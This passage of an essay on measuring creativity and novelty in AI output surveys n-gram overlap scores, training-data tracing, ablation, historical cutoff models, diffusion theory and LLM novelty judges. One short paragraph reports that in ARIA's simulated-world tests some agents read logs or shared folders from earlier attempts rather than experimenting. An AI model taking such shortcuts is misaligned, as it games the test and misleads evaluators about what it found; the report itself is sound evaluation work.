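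The size of what a model's text shares with its training data matters less than how likely two writers are to come up with the same thing independently, and how much of the work's interest depends on it. Eight words of *Macbeth* belong to Shakespeare, even though a proof technique that takes a page to carry out may belong to everyone.

A text can be creative even if all its parts are old. Boden counts William Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump as creative because the combination was new, although hearts and pumps were already familiar. The counterargument is that large borrowed parts already have merit of their own. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) compare language models to DJs, who blend existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers. Blending can take skill too. A good cento, a poem made entirely of lines from other poems, takes real skill, but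 the credit for a beautiful line goes to the poet who wrote it, while the compiler gets credit for the selection and order. It seems right to divide credit the same way for a model, provided someone can identify the passages it borrowed.

### An inspiring set the size of the web

The inspiring set was meant for this comparison, but Ritchie admitted that its limits are hard to define when it includes whatever the designer had read. Alison Pease and colleagues suggested separating the items a designer knew from those that influenced the program. For a language model, that would mean identifying the training documents that shaped a particular poem, which nobody can do.

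Ritchie handles near copies by counting a poem as a copy if it falls within a chosen distance of an existing poem, but this also stops being informative at this scale. If the distance is small, almost every poem a model writes counts as new, and if it is large, almost none does. The result also depends on how distance is measured. "Sleep mends the frayed cuff of the day" shares no two consecutive words with Shakespeare's line but repeats its idea, so it counts as new under a measure that compares words and might count as a copy under one that compares meanings.

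*Creative Priming* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing a model's response with a reference set, such as the model's earlier responses. It argues that the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to humanity is shrinking as models are trained on more text. This method is practical, but it doesn't test whether a response is new relative to the training data. A memorised poem would count as new if the model had never printed it before.

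### Counting word sequences

The simplest overlap measure is the share of a text's *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, that never appear in the training data. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates this measure with letters in place of words. In its example, a tiny corpus lacks one of the five letters in "lloyd", two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both runs of four. Longer runs are more often new, whether a person or a model writes them.

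The same is true of real text. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) tested small models trained on Wikipedia articles. In the models' output, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6 per cent in articles the models hadn't seen. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17 to 22 per cent for the models and 31 per cent for the articles. Nearly all sequences longer than six words were new, and the models produced a higher share of new ones than the human text did. A researcher could therefore use the same models to show that machines are more or less original than people, depending on the sequence length chosen.

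Counting the passages a model copies word for word gives at best an upper limit on how new the meaning of its output is. Exact copies nearly always repeat the meaning of the original, but the count misses paraphrases, which repeat it in different words.

### The Creativity Index

Lu and colleagues' Creativity Index tries to avoid choosing a single length. It measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from fragments of the web:

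1. Choose a reference corpus. Lu and colleagues used RedPajama, which has about 900 million web documents.
2. Find every sequence of at least *L* words that the text shares with the corpus.
3. Calculate the share of the text's words that lie outside all these matches. This is the text's *L*-uniqueness.
4. Repeat for larger values of *L* and add up the results.

An algorithm called DJ Search makes the second step fast. It extends a match from the first word until the match fails, then moves the starting point forward by one word. It doesn't need to recheck the words in between, because any part of a matching phrase also matches. It therefore makes at most twice as many look-ups as there are words.

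Suppose two passages have 20 words each. Passage A contains one 12-word phrase from the web and eight unmatched words. Passage B contains three separate five-word phrases from the web and five unmatched words.

| Minimum length *L* | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| 6 to 12, each | 8/20 = 0.40 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| **Sum from 5 to 12** | 3.20 | 7.25 |
| **Average from 5 to 12** | 0.40 | 0.91 |

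A looks more original when the minimum match length is five words, but B looks much more original over the whole range of lengths. The second result is probably better, since five-word phrases are often clichés and a 12-word match is more likely to be a quotation. But the ranking depends on the range chosen, and the definition of creativity doesn't determine which range to use.

Lu and colleagues found that the index of professional writers and historical figures was on average 66.2 per cent higher than that of older models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. In novel writing, the gap widened from 52.2 to 102.5 per cent when the study included near matches, which DJ Search finds by comparing the meanings of individual words, so some of the models' apparently new wording was paraphrase. Training on people's preferences lowered the models' index by 30.1 per cent when only exact matches counted but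 by 8.9 per cent when near matches counted too, which suggests that the training reduced variety in their phrasing more than in their content.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for one pair of models. When OLMo-7B wrote single lines of poetry, 41 per cent of its five-word sequences were absent from its training data, compared with 71 per cent for the version further trained on instructions and preferences. They suggest that the results may differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web text. If so, the choice of corpus can reverse a conclusion about how further training affects originality.

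Padmakumar and colleagues also include quality in their score, which is the harmonic mean 2*oq*/(*o* + *q*). Here *o* is the share of unseen sequences and *q* is a quality rating from 0 to 1. A nonsensical line with *o* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2 scores 0.33, while a decent line with 0.6 for both scores 0.6. A plain average would give the nonsensical line 0.55. The formula is a sensible way to require both novelty and value, although the quality ratings come from another language model.

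### Tracing phrases to documents

A score doesn't show where a phrase came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does, for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. An average response takes about four and a half seconds, because the tool keeps a sorted index of the whole corpus and can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It works in five steps:

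1. Find the longest stretches of the response that occur verbatim in the training data.
2. Keep the stretches that are long or contain rare words, about one for every 20 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely they match the prompt and response as a whole.

In one example, an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace found the phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. Learning this might make a reader admire the line less.

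In another example, a model wrote out a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the whole calculation appeared word for word in its training data. That match is much weaker evidence of copying, because 210 is the right answer and the notation is standard. A model that did the calculation itself would write the same thing. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the output.

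OLMoTrace also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in pieces of code, which broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

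Newer tools tolerate such changes better. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) tested its tool on sentences that GPT-5.4 had paraphrased from a collection of 10,000 documents, and the tool identified the right document 9.8 percentage points more often than its predecessor. *InfiniSearch* (2026) searches an OLMo training corpus without requiring verbatim matches, and the documents it retrieves are on average more relevant than those OLMoTrace retrieves. However, relevance is weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared phrase, because many documents may be relevant to a story about hobbits without any of them being its source.

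### Do the scores agree with expert judgement?

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test so far in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They paid 26 professional writers to read passages closely, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by OLMo models. They counted an expression as creative if the writers judged that it made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was original.

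Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be judged creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in *n*-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds. But about 91 per cent of the judgments on the most novel quarter of expressions were not "creative". In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5 had a character pray in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is new but failed the test of making sense in context. Conversely, a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses only plain words.

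The writers rated 9 per cent of expressions in the top quarter as original, compared with about 7 per cent of all expressions. That is a modest improvement on a low base, so the 91 per cent figure is less damaging to the measure than it sounds. As a developer, I would worry more that in the OLMo models' text, though not in the human text, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. Training a model to raise its novelty score could easily make its prose worse.

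Saakyan and colleagues also tested the Creativity Index on pairs of passages in which trained writers and language models had imitated famous authors. Experts tended to prefer the passage with the higher index. The number of original expressions GPT-5 found in each passage predicted their preferences slightly better, and adding the index to that count didn't significantly improve the prediction.

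A different group, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tried the index on three kinds of text:

| Comparison | Index for the "creative" set | Index for the "uncreative" set |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots by people and by language models | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Unconventional and conventional uses of household objects | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Introductions to accepted and rejected research papers | 0.71 | 0.71 |

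The one success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled all the human plots creative and all the machine plots uncreative. The index may only have distinguished human writing from machine writing, which it does well. In the 2024 study, it beat the strongest trained detector of machine text in five of six fields. The failures also have other possible explanations. The researchers had rewritten the household solutions in a uniform style, which left few differences in wording for the index to measure, and conferences reject papers for many reasons besides a lack of creativity.

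The gap between human and machine plots also depended on the range of *L*. With one reference corpus, the gap was 0.11 when *L* ran from 5 to 7 and 0.05 when *L* ran from 5 to 11.

Tutone and colleagues studied stories by newer models, including GPT-5.2, and found almost no relation between the index and readers' ratings of creativity (a correlation of 0.07 across 200 stories). This is weaker evidence than the writers' close reading because each story had only about two ratings, mostly from non-experts. Many readers may also have rated wording that the index never measured, since 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers and the stories were available in Italian translation.

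### Borrowed plots and ideas

A story can take its whole plot from another without sharing a phrase. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can infringe copyright, since the law also protects expressive elements such as narrative structure and the relations between characters. Human borrowing is just as easy to miss. In *Matching Meaning at Scale*, Wu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) looked for John Locke's influence in eighteenth-century texts and found substantially more implicit borrowing when they searched by meaning than by shared wording. Comparisons between people and models that rely on shared wording can therefore understate borrowing by both.

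In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) measure repeated plot elements by comparing a story with a model's other attempts at it. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a Franz Kafka story in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and 16 mention a bakery.

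To compute their Sui Generis score, they cut a story off at successive points and have the model write 20 continuations from each. They then ask GPT-4 whether each continuation contains a given plot element. If a share *p* of the continuations contain it, the element gets −ln *p* for that cut, which is 0.69 if half contain it and 3.00 if one in twenty does. The final score is an average weighted toward the earlier cuts, because an element is more predictable if the model produces it after seeing little of the story.

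The scores correlated at 0.55 with readers' ratings of surprise, much better than the Creativity Index, though on only nine stories. The method also works without access to training data. But it measures how predictable a plot is for a model, so a plot that the model took from an obscure story and used once would look unique. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) adds that the score is based on short segments, not the whole narrative.

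*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) compares stories with known sources instead. It counts a story as memorised if at least two of its plot, theme and resolution closely match the source, then checks the characters:

| | Characters match | Characters differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Story memorised** | Faithful retelling | Disguised memorisation |
| **Story not memorised** | Spin-off | Original |

Phrase-matching tools miss the "Disguised memorisation" category. The "Original" label needs more caution. All three models reproduced the plot of *The Tortoise and the Hare* completely, while their versions of works from the Urdu canon were labelled original. The study attributes this to the Urdu works being missing from the training data. The models couldn't copy stories they didn't know, so the label is weak evidence of creativity here.

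### What a match proves

A long match can establish copying almost beyond doubt, because coincidence can't plausibly explain it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, generated hundreds of pages of the novel nearly word for word. As a control, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) ran its extraction test on four books published after the models were trained, and recovered only common material such as copyright notices and a Bible verse.

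Finding no match proves much less, because the source may be missing from the corpus or the model may have changed the wording. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates in training as models become more capable. A model may therefore have learned an idea thoroughly from documents that share no phrase with its output.

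Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation, so researchers often search only a sample. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for test questions, covering all the later training data but only 1 per cent of the much larger initial collection. It found no duplicates of one set of puzzles. But if 50 documents in the initial collection had contained such a puzzle, a random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 60 per cent chance of missing them all.

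Outsiders can't search even a sample of a closed model's training data. Lu and colleagues recognised that a public corpus would inflate GPT-4's index, because GPT-4 had learned from newer and private text, so they compared its writing with text generated by other language models instead. Human novelists scored 30.3 per cent higher. But that comparison measures how much GPT-4 writes like other models, not how much it copies. An outsider who finds a long passage of a closed model's output on the web can still make a strong case that the model copied it, but finding nothing doesn't rule out copying. The developer, who holds the full training data, could search it with a tool like OLMoTrace and let evaluators submit passages without releasing the data.

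## Removing knowledge and examining mechanisms

OLMoTrace can find a training document that shares a phrase with a model's story, but the model might have written the phrase anyway. The most direct way to test whether the system needed that source to produce the work is to remove the source and run the system again.

### Comparing results with and without a piece of knowledge

Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, turned this idea into a measure to detect programs whose authors had tuned them to reach particular results. Their main example was AM. Its apparently independent move from set theory to number theory depended on carefully crafted knowledge that led it to treat "bags", collections that can contain repeats, as numbers. They borrowed their standard from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory devised to explain one fact needs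 independent support. Similarly, a program built to re-invent certain things should also produce good things that its author didn't have in mind.

Let *K* be everything the programmer supplied, including rules, data and settings, and let *K*′ be one part of it. The evaluator runs the program with all of *K*, runs it again without *K*′, and lists the valued items that have disappeared. Some will be re-inventions, meaning that they were already in the inspiring set, and the rest will be new. The measure is their ratio:

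ft(*K*′) = lost re-inventions / lost new items

Suppose a joke program writes twelve good jokes, five of which were in books its author had studied. Without *K*′, a list of animal puns, it writes only nine. Two of the three missing jokes came from the books and one was new, so the ratio is 2. The list did more to reproduce old jokes than to find new ones. Other parts of the program's knowledge could give very different results:

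| Knowledge removed | Known jokes lost | New jokes lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of animal puns | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pronouncing dictionary | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Template for one famous riddle | 1 | 0 | Undefined |
| Everything | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

Colton and colleagues call knowledge like the riddle template "fine-tuned", because a program loses only re-inventions when it is removed. They suggest judging a whole program by the highest ratio among its parts. That seems harsh, since the joke program would score at least 2 even if it wrote a thousand good new jokes by other means.

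Removing one part at a time can also miss a joke's dependence on *K*. If two parts of *K* can each supply the same joke, the program can still produce it after losing either one, so both parts look irrelevant. An evaluator would have to remove them together to detect the dependence, and twenty parts allow more than a million combinations. If the program makes random choices, a joke may also disappear by chance, so the evaluator would need to run each combination several times.

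Colton and colleagues did not calculate the ratio for any real program. They offered it mainly to researchers who are still building a program and can record what inspired them, because an inspiring set is hard to reconstruct later. Their discussion of HR shows the kind of evidence they wanted. Colton had added a rule to HR so that it could re-invent a concept from group theory, elements that are their own inverses. The same rule led HR to the square numbers in number theory.

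### Models that stop at a date

HR's users could switch a rule off. To remove an idea from a language model, developers would have to find and delete every document that conveys it, then retrain the model. Leaving out all text written after a chosen date is simpler, because it removes every later discovery at once. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a cutoff of 1911, to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

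Asking a current model to pretend it has an earlier cutoff is a poor substitute for training one on older text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such prompts do not reliably remove what the model knows about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that current models wrote unconvincingly as people from the past, and concluded that only training on period text can guarantee that a model avoids anachronism. That guarantee also requires every document to be dated correctly.

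Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested how well five such models keep to their cutoffs by asking them about 1,744 historical events. An answer passed the loose standard if it added correct information about the event, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, loose | Later events recalled, loose |
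|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also recall little of what leaked into it. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its recall of 0.6 per cent of the later events suggests that about 3 per cent of them were in its training text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The library catalogue had dated some later volumes by the year the series began.

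Talkie has similar problems. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though its training text had been filtered for anachronisms. Modern ideas can also enter after the initial training. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers, and a smaller version trained this way answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by limiting TypewriterLM's example answers almost entirely to words from the historical passages they were based on.

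### What the historical models have discovered

Models trained only on older knowledge have so far discovered little. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900 and gave evidence that later led to quantum mechanics and relativity. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it, and most of its attempts failed. The suggestion may not have been new to the model, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier.

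Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment in which a passenger in a lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Reaching that idea was one of the hardest steps towards general relativity, so a success would mostly have shown that the model could work out the consequences of that idea. Even mentioning the photoelectric effect is a hint, because physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which ones mattered. A fairer test would include puzzles from the period that led nowhere.

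Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could program in Python, which did not exist when that text was written. They showed the models a few example programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, a model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but with 100 attempts, it could also have changed the sign by luck.

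The failures are also hard to interpret, because the models are small and trained on poor text. Levine and colleagues estimate that training on conventional machine transcriptions of old documents is only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

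A model's knowledge can also become sparse before its official cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and found that its surprisal on historical events began to rise before that year. The court chronicles that dominate its material for that period end in 1820, because officials didn't compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. A physics model could have the same gap in the years just before a discovery, where the most useful evidence is likely to be.

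*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies in the kind of reasoning required, not just the data. Einstein had too few observations to infer general relativity from a pattern in them, and he could not deduce its axioms because they were the starting point for deduction. He needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain the facts. Zahavy says that language models are structurally incapable of this step, though they could plausibly prove theorems from Einstein's premises. The paper explains well why the discovery was hard, but it doesn't show that a network trained on text can never propose a good explanation. Hla's results add little support, since a model that small would probably fail at much easier physics.

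### Making a modern model forget

A modern model would be a stronger candidate if researchers could remove one discovery from it and leave its other abilities intact. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes doing this by "unlearning", further training that makes a model lose chosen knowledge. For example, researchers could make a model forget a well-known fast method for finding a word in a text, along with every explanation, paraphrase and intermediate result that leads to it. They would then ask the model to devise an efficient method, and automatically test the program it writes.

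Yang ran no experiment, and current unlearning methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it, so a little retraining brings it back. Even with better methods, researchers testing the proposal would have to decide which steps the model may keep. A theorem follows from its axioms, so removing everything that implies it would make rediscovery impossible. Success would prove little if the model kept the last step before the theorem, and failure might only mean that it had lost too much basic mathematics.

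*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, leaves the model's knowledge in place and rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms of their field. This takes much less computation than retraining, and it prevents a model from answering just because it recognises a name. But a model that knows the discovery may still recognise the disguised problem.

### How image generators depart from their training images

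Evaluators can also study the mechanism that turns training examples into new work. The clearest case is the diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture appears. Developers train it by adding noise to real images and having it estimate the clean ones.

In principle, a network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new. Its best estimate for a noisy image *x* is an average of all the training images, in which each image *y* has a weight proportional to

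exp(−‖*x* − *ay*‖² / 2*σ*²)

Here *σ* is the amount of noise, *a* is how strongly the original image shows through, and ‖*x* − *ay*‖ is the distance between the noisy image *x* and the faded training image *ay*. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so the process ends in a copy of that image. Real networks produce new images because they don't reach this ideal solution.

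Kamb and Ganguli, in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, explain how one kind of network misses it. A convolutional network has two limits:

- **Locality:** it decides each pixel by looking only at a patch of the image around it.
- **Equivariance:** it applies the same rule everywhere, so it mostly can't tell which part of the image a patch comes from.

Their theory therefore applies the formula to patches instead of whole images. Each pixel follows the training patches that best match its surroundings, wherever those patches appeared in the original images. Neighbouring pixels can follow different images, so the result is a mosaic whose pieces agree locally. The patches start large and shrink as the noise falls, so the early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail.

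Suppose the training set contains one black image and one white one, and the network processes patches of three by three pixels. Each pixel then takes the majority colour of its patch. A perfect network could produce only the two originals, but this one can also produce vertical stripes if each stripe is at least two pixels wide. An image 32 pixels wide allows about 2.7 million such patterns.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their predictions with the outputs of trained networks that started from the same noise. They set the patch sizes to match each network, but otherwise the theory needs no training. On four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and faces, the median *r*² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also explains the familiar fault of clothes with too many sleeves or legs, which occurs because distant parts of a picture don't constrain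 one another. The match was weaker, at about 0.77, for networks that also use attention, which connects distant parts. Most current image generators use attention and follow text prompts, so the theory explains them only partly.

Lukoianov, Yuan, Solomon and Sitzmann (2025) later disputed where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, they found that even a simple linear method becomes local when fitted to natural images, because nearby pixels tend to be related. If they are right, the network learns much of this limit from the images rather than getting it from its design.

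Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat (2024) had earlier tested the causal question almost directly by training two networks on separate sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, each network reproduced its own training photographs, but with about 100,000 photographs each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. No single photograph can have been essential to that face, because the networks shared none. Yet the face was hardly either network's own invention, since both arrived at it from what faces generally have in common.

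Kamb and Ganguli use "creativity" to mean producing images far from the training data, so they mean only novelty. Their theory is strong evidence that these networks don't just copy whole training images, and it confirms that they recombine parts. A patch of a few pixels is as generic as a common word, but a large patch from an early step may copy a whole sleeve.

As with Claude's rhyming couplet, being able to explain the process doesn't make it uncreative. The better objection is that the process lacks the evaluation that Sutton considers essential to discovery. The network makes neighbouring patches agree, but nothing in the process judges the finished picture or discards a bad one, so the network produces a shirt with three sleeves as readily as one with two.

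### Tasks small enough to count every possibility

Researchers who build the whole training set can tell exactly which outputs are new. Nagarajan, Wu, Ding and Raghunathan (2025) did this in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*. In one task, they invented a set of parents with many children each, and trained models on strings that named two siblings and then their parent. The training data left out many sibling pairs. A parent with ten children has 45 pairs, so if training includes 15, the model can still discover 30. The task is a simple version of finding an unnoticed connection between two familiar things, as in a pun. In another task, models had to construct new patterns that followed a fixed rule.

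The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a model writes 1,000 strings, of which 600 are valid. If 250 of those are copies from the training data and another 100 repeat new strings the model has already written, 250 remain and the score is 25 per cent.

Models trained in the usual way, to predict one token at a time, did worse and copied more than models trained to predict several tokens together. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut in training. When a model learns to predict the parent, it already has both children as input, so it only has to look up their parent. To invent a new pair, it must choose a parent before it writes anything and then pick two of that parent's children, and ordinary training gives it little practice at this.

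Nagarajan and colleagues also tried adding randomness through the input instead of through the temperature. They put a random string at the start of each training example and gave the model a new random string whenever they wanted a new answer. This worked about as well as drawing tokens at random, and sometimes better, even when the model always chose its most probable token. One likely reason is that the model can choose a whole plan at the start and doesn't have to keep a series of random choices consistent.

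These results are clear because the tasks are so simplified. Every valid string counts equally, so the score measures novelty and correctness but not degrees of value. The models were also small and wrote their answers directly. A current model could name the parent in a reasoning trace before choosing the children, which would remove much of the difficulty.

*Combinatorial Creativity* (2025), by Schapiro and colleagues, treats value as a matter of degree by scoring each output for novelty and usefulness. More novel outputs tended to be less useful, and this trade-off persisted as the models grew. Schapiro and colleagues therefore doubt the long-term creative potential of current language models. But all their models were tiny by current standards, so the trend is weak evidence about today's largest models.

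Other artificial worlds test whether a model can find a hidden rule. In an experiment that 张 describes, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. Since a model can predict accurately without having learned a correct general law, there is good reason to examine what it has learned as well as its predictions.

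*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses invented physics, so a model can't succeed by remembering a textbook. The test has separate stages for inferring the rules, stating them, making predictions and reviewing the work. An evaluator can therefore see whether a wrong prediction came from a wrong rule or from a mistake in applying the right one.

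Inventing the rules keeps the answers out of the training data, but the answers can still leak during the test. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, put AI agents in simulated worlds and had them work out the hidden rules by experiment. In early runs, some agents could see logs or shared folders from previous attempts and sometimes looked there instead of experimenting.

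## Do these criteria work for AI research ideas and discoveries?

When an agent explores a simulated world, the people who wrote the hidden rules can check whether it found them. In real research, nobody knows the answers in advance. Testing whether an idea works may take months, and checking whether it is new means searching a literature that no reader knows in full.

### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

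In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had more than 100 language-processing researchers write ideas or rate human and AI ideas without knowing their source. The raters gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, but thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, which took each of them more than 100 hours, and had others review the resulting papers. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on every measure, and the AI ideas no longer scored higher.

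Novelty was one of those measures, which is odd, because writing code for an idea doesn't make it less new. Perhaps the first raters were partly rating the description. A proposal can sound original before anyone works out the details, and working them out may turn it into something familiar.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for earlier work behind 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts found that 24 per cent of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. The systems that wrote the proposals are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But it suggests that people who only rate a proposal can miss a source they would have found if asked to look.

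### Handing the judgment to a language model

Careful reading is slow, and an AI system may propose hundreds of ideas. Most developers therefore use a novelty judge, a language model that decides whether an idea is new compared with earlier work. They use it to report how novel their system's ideas are, and often the system itself uses it to choose which ideas to develop.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six of these judges on ideas from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary of the study, describes three pools of ideas:

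- **High novelty:** 154 accepted papers from the top-rated tenth of their research area. Most reviewers had praised each paper's originality and none had disputed it.
- **Lower novelty:** 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth. Most reviewers had disputed each paper's originality and none had praised it.
- **AI-written:** 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in a single pass, knowing only the research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the human idea they paired it with.

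In some tests, the judge had to pick the more novel of two ideas. One version of the prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which one they had found novel. Another version asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with one AI-written idea, this small change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50 per cent. Ties count as wrong answers, so part of the drop may come from the judge being undecided. Still, its verdict changed on 55.8 per cent of the pairs, and at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, even if the assumption about the AI-written ideas is incorrect.

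When both ideas came from people, the same cut changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers, as most do, would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier of the two.

In other tests, the judge saw one idea and decided whether it was novel enough for a top conference. The table shows five of the judges' scores on the human ideas, out of 100. The score gives equal weight to recognising ideas that were novel enough and recognising those that weren't.

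| Judge | Full criteria | No warning against trivial contributions | No criteria at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 |

No prompt is best for all of them. Even these scores may overstate how well the judges assess novelty, because the two human pools also differ in overall quality. A judge could get many answers right just by recognising a strong abstract.

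Giving the judge five abstracts of related work helped some models and made little difference to others. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases where the judge was right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In one, the idea joined two concepts, and the judge had at first agreed with the reviewers that it was novel. After seeing a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". But the papers didn't show that anyone had combined the two concepts before. Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump would fail the same test, because hearts and pumps were both already known.

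More expensive methods didn't solve the problem. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6, with unlimited web searches, cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with five abstracts but scored 11 points lower on a test that included AI-written ideas. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt. A computer science professor spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs without knowing which ideas were AI-written, and preferred the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the best pairwise judge had got wrong. This result comes from only one expert.

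Other researchers have found that models are too generous when they judge novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, report that models avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for novelty even where there is none. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) used the same collection of 1,381 expert-written ideas and found that six models bunched their scores in the middle of a five-point scale. Earlier work had found that models' written reasons resembled human ones, so a model can evidently give sensible reasons and still give an inaccurate score. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges rated research questions written by models as highly novel, contradicting human experts, and often missed that a question was narrow or tied to its source.

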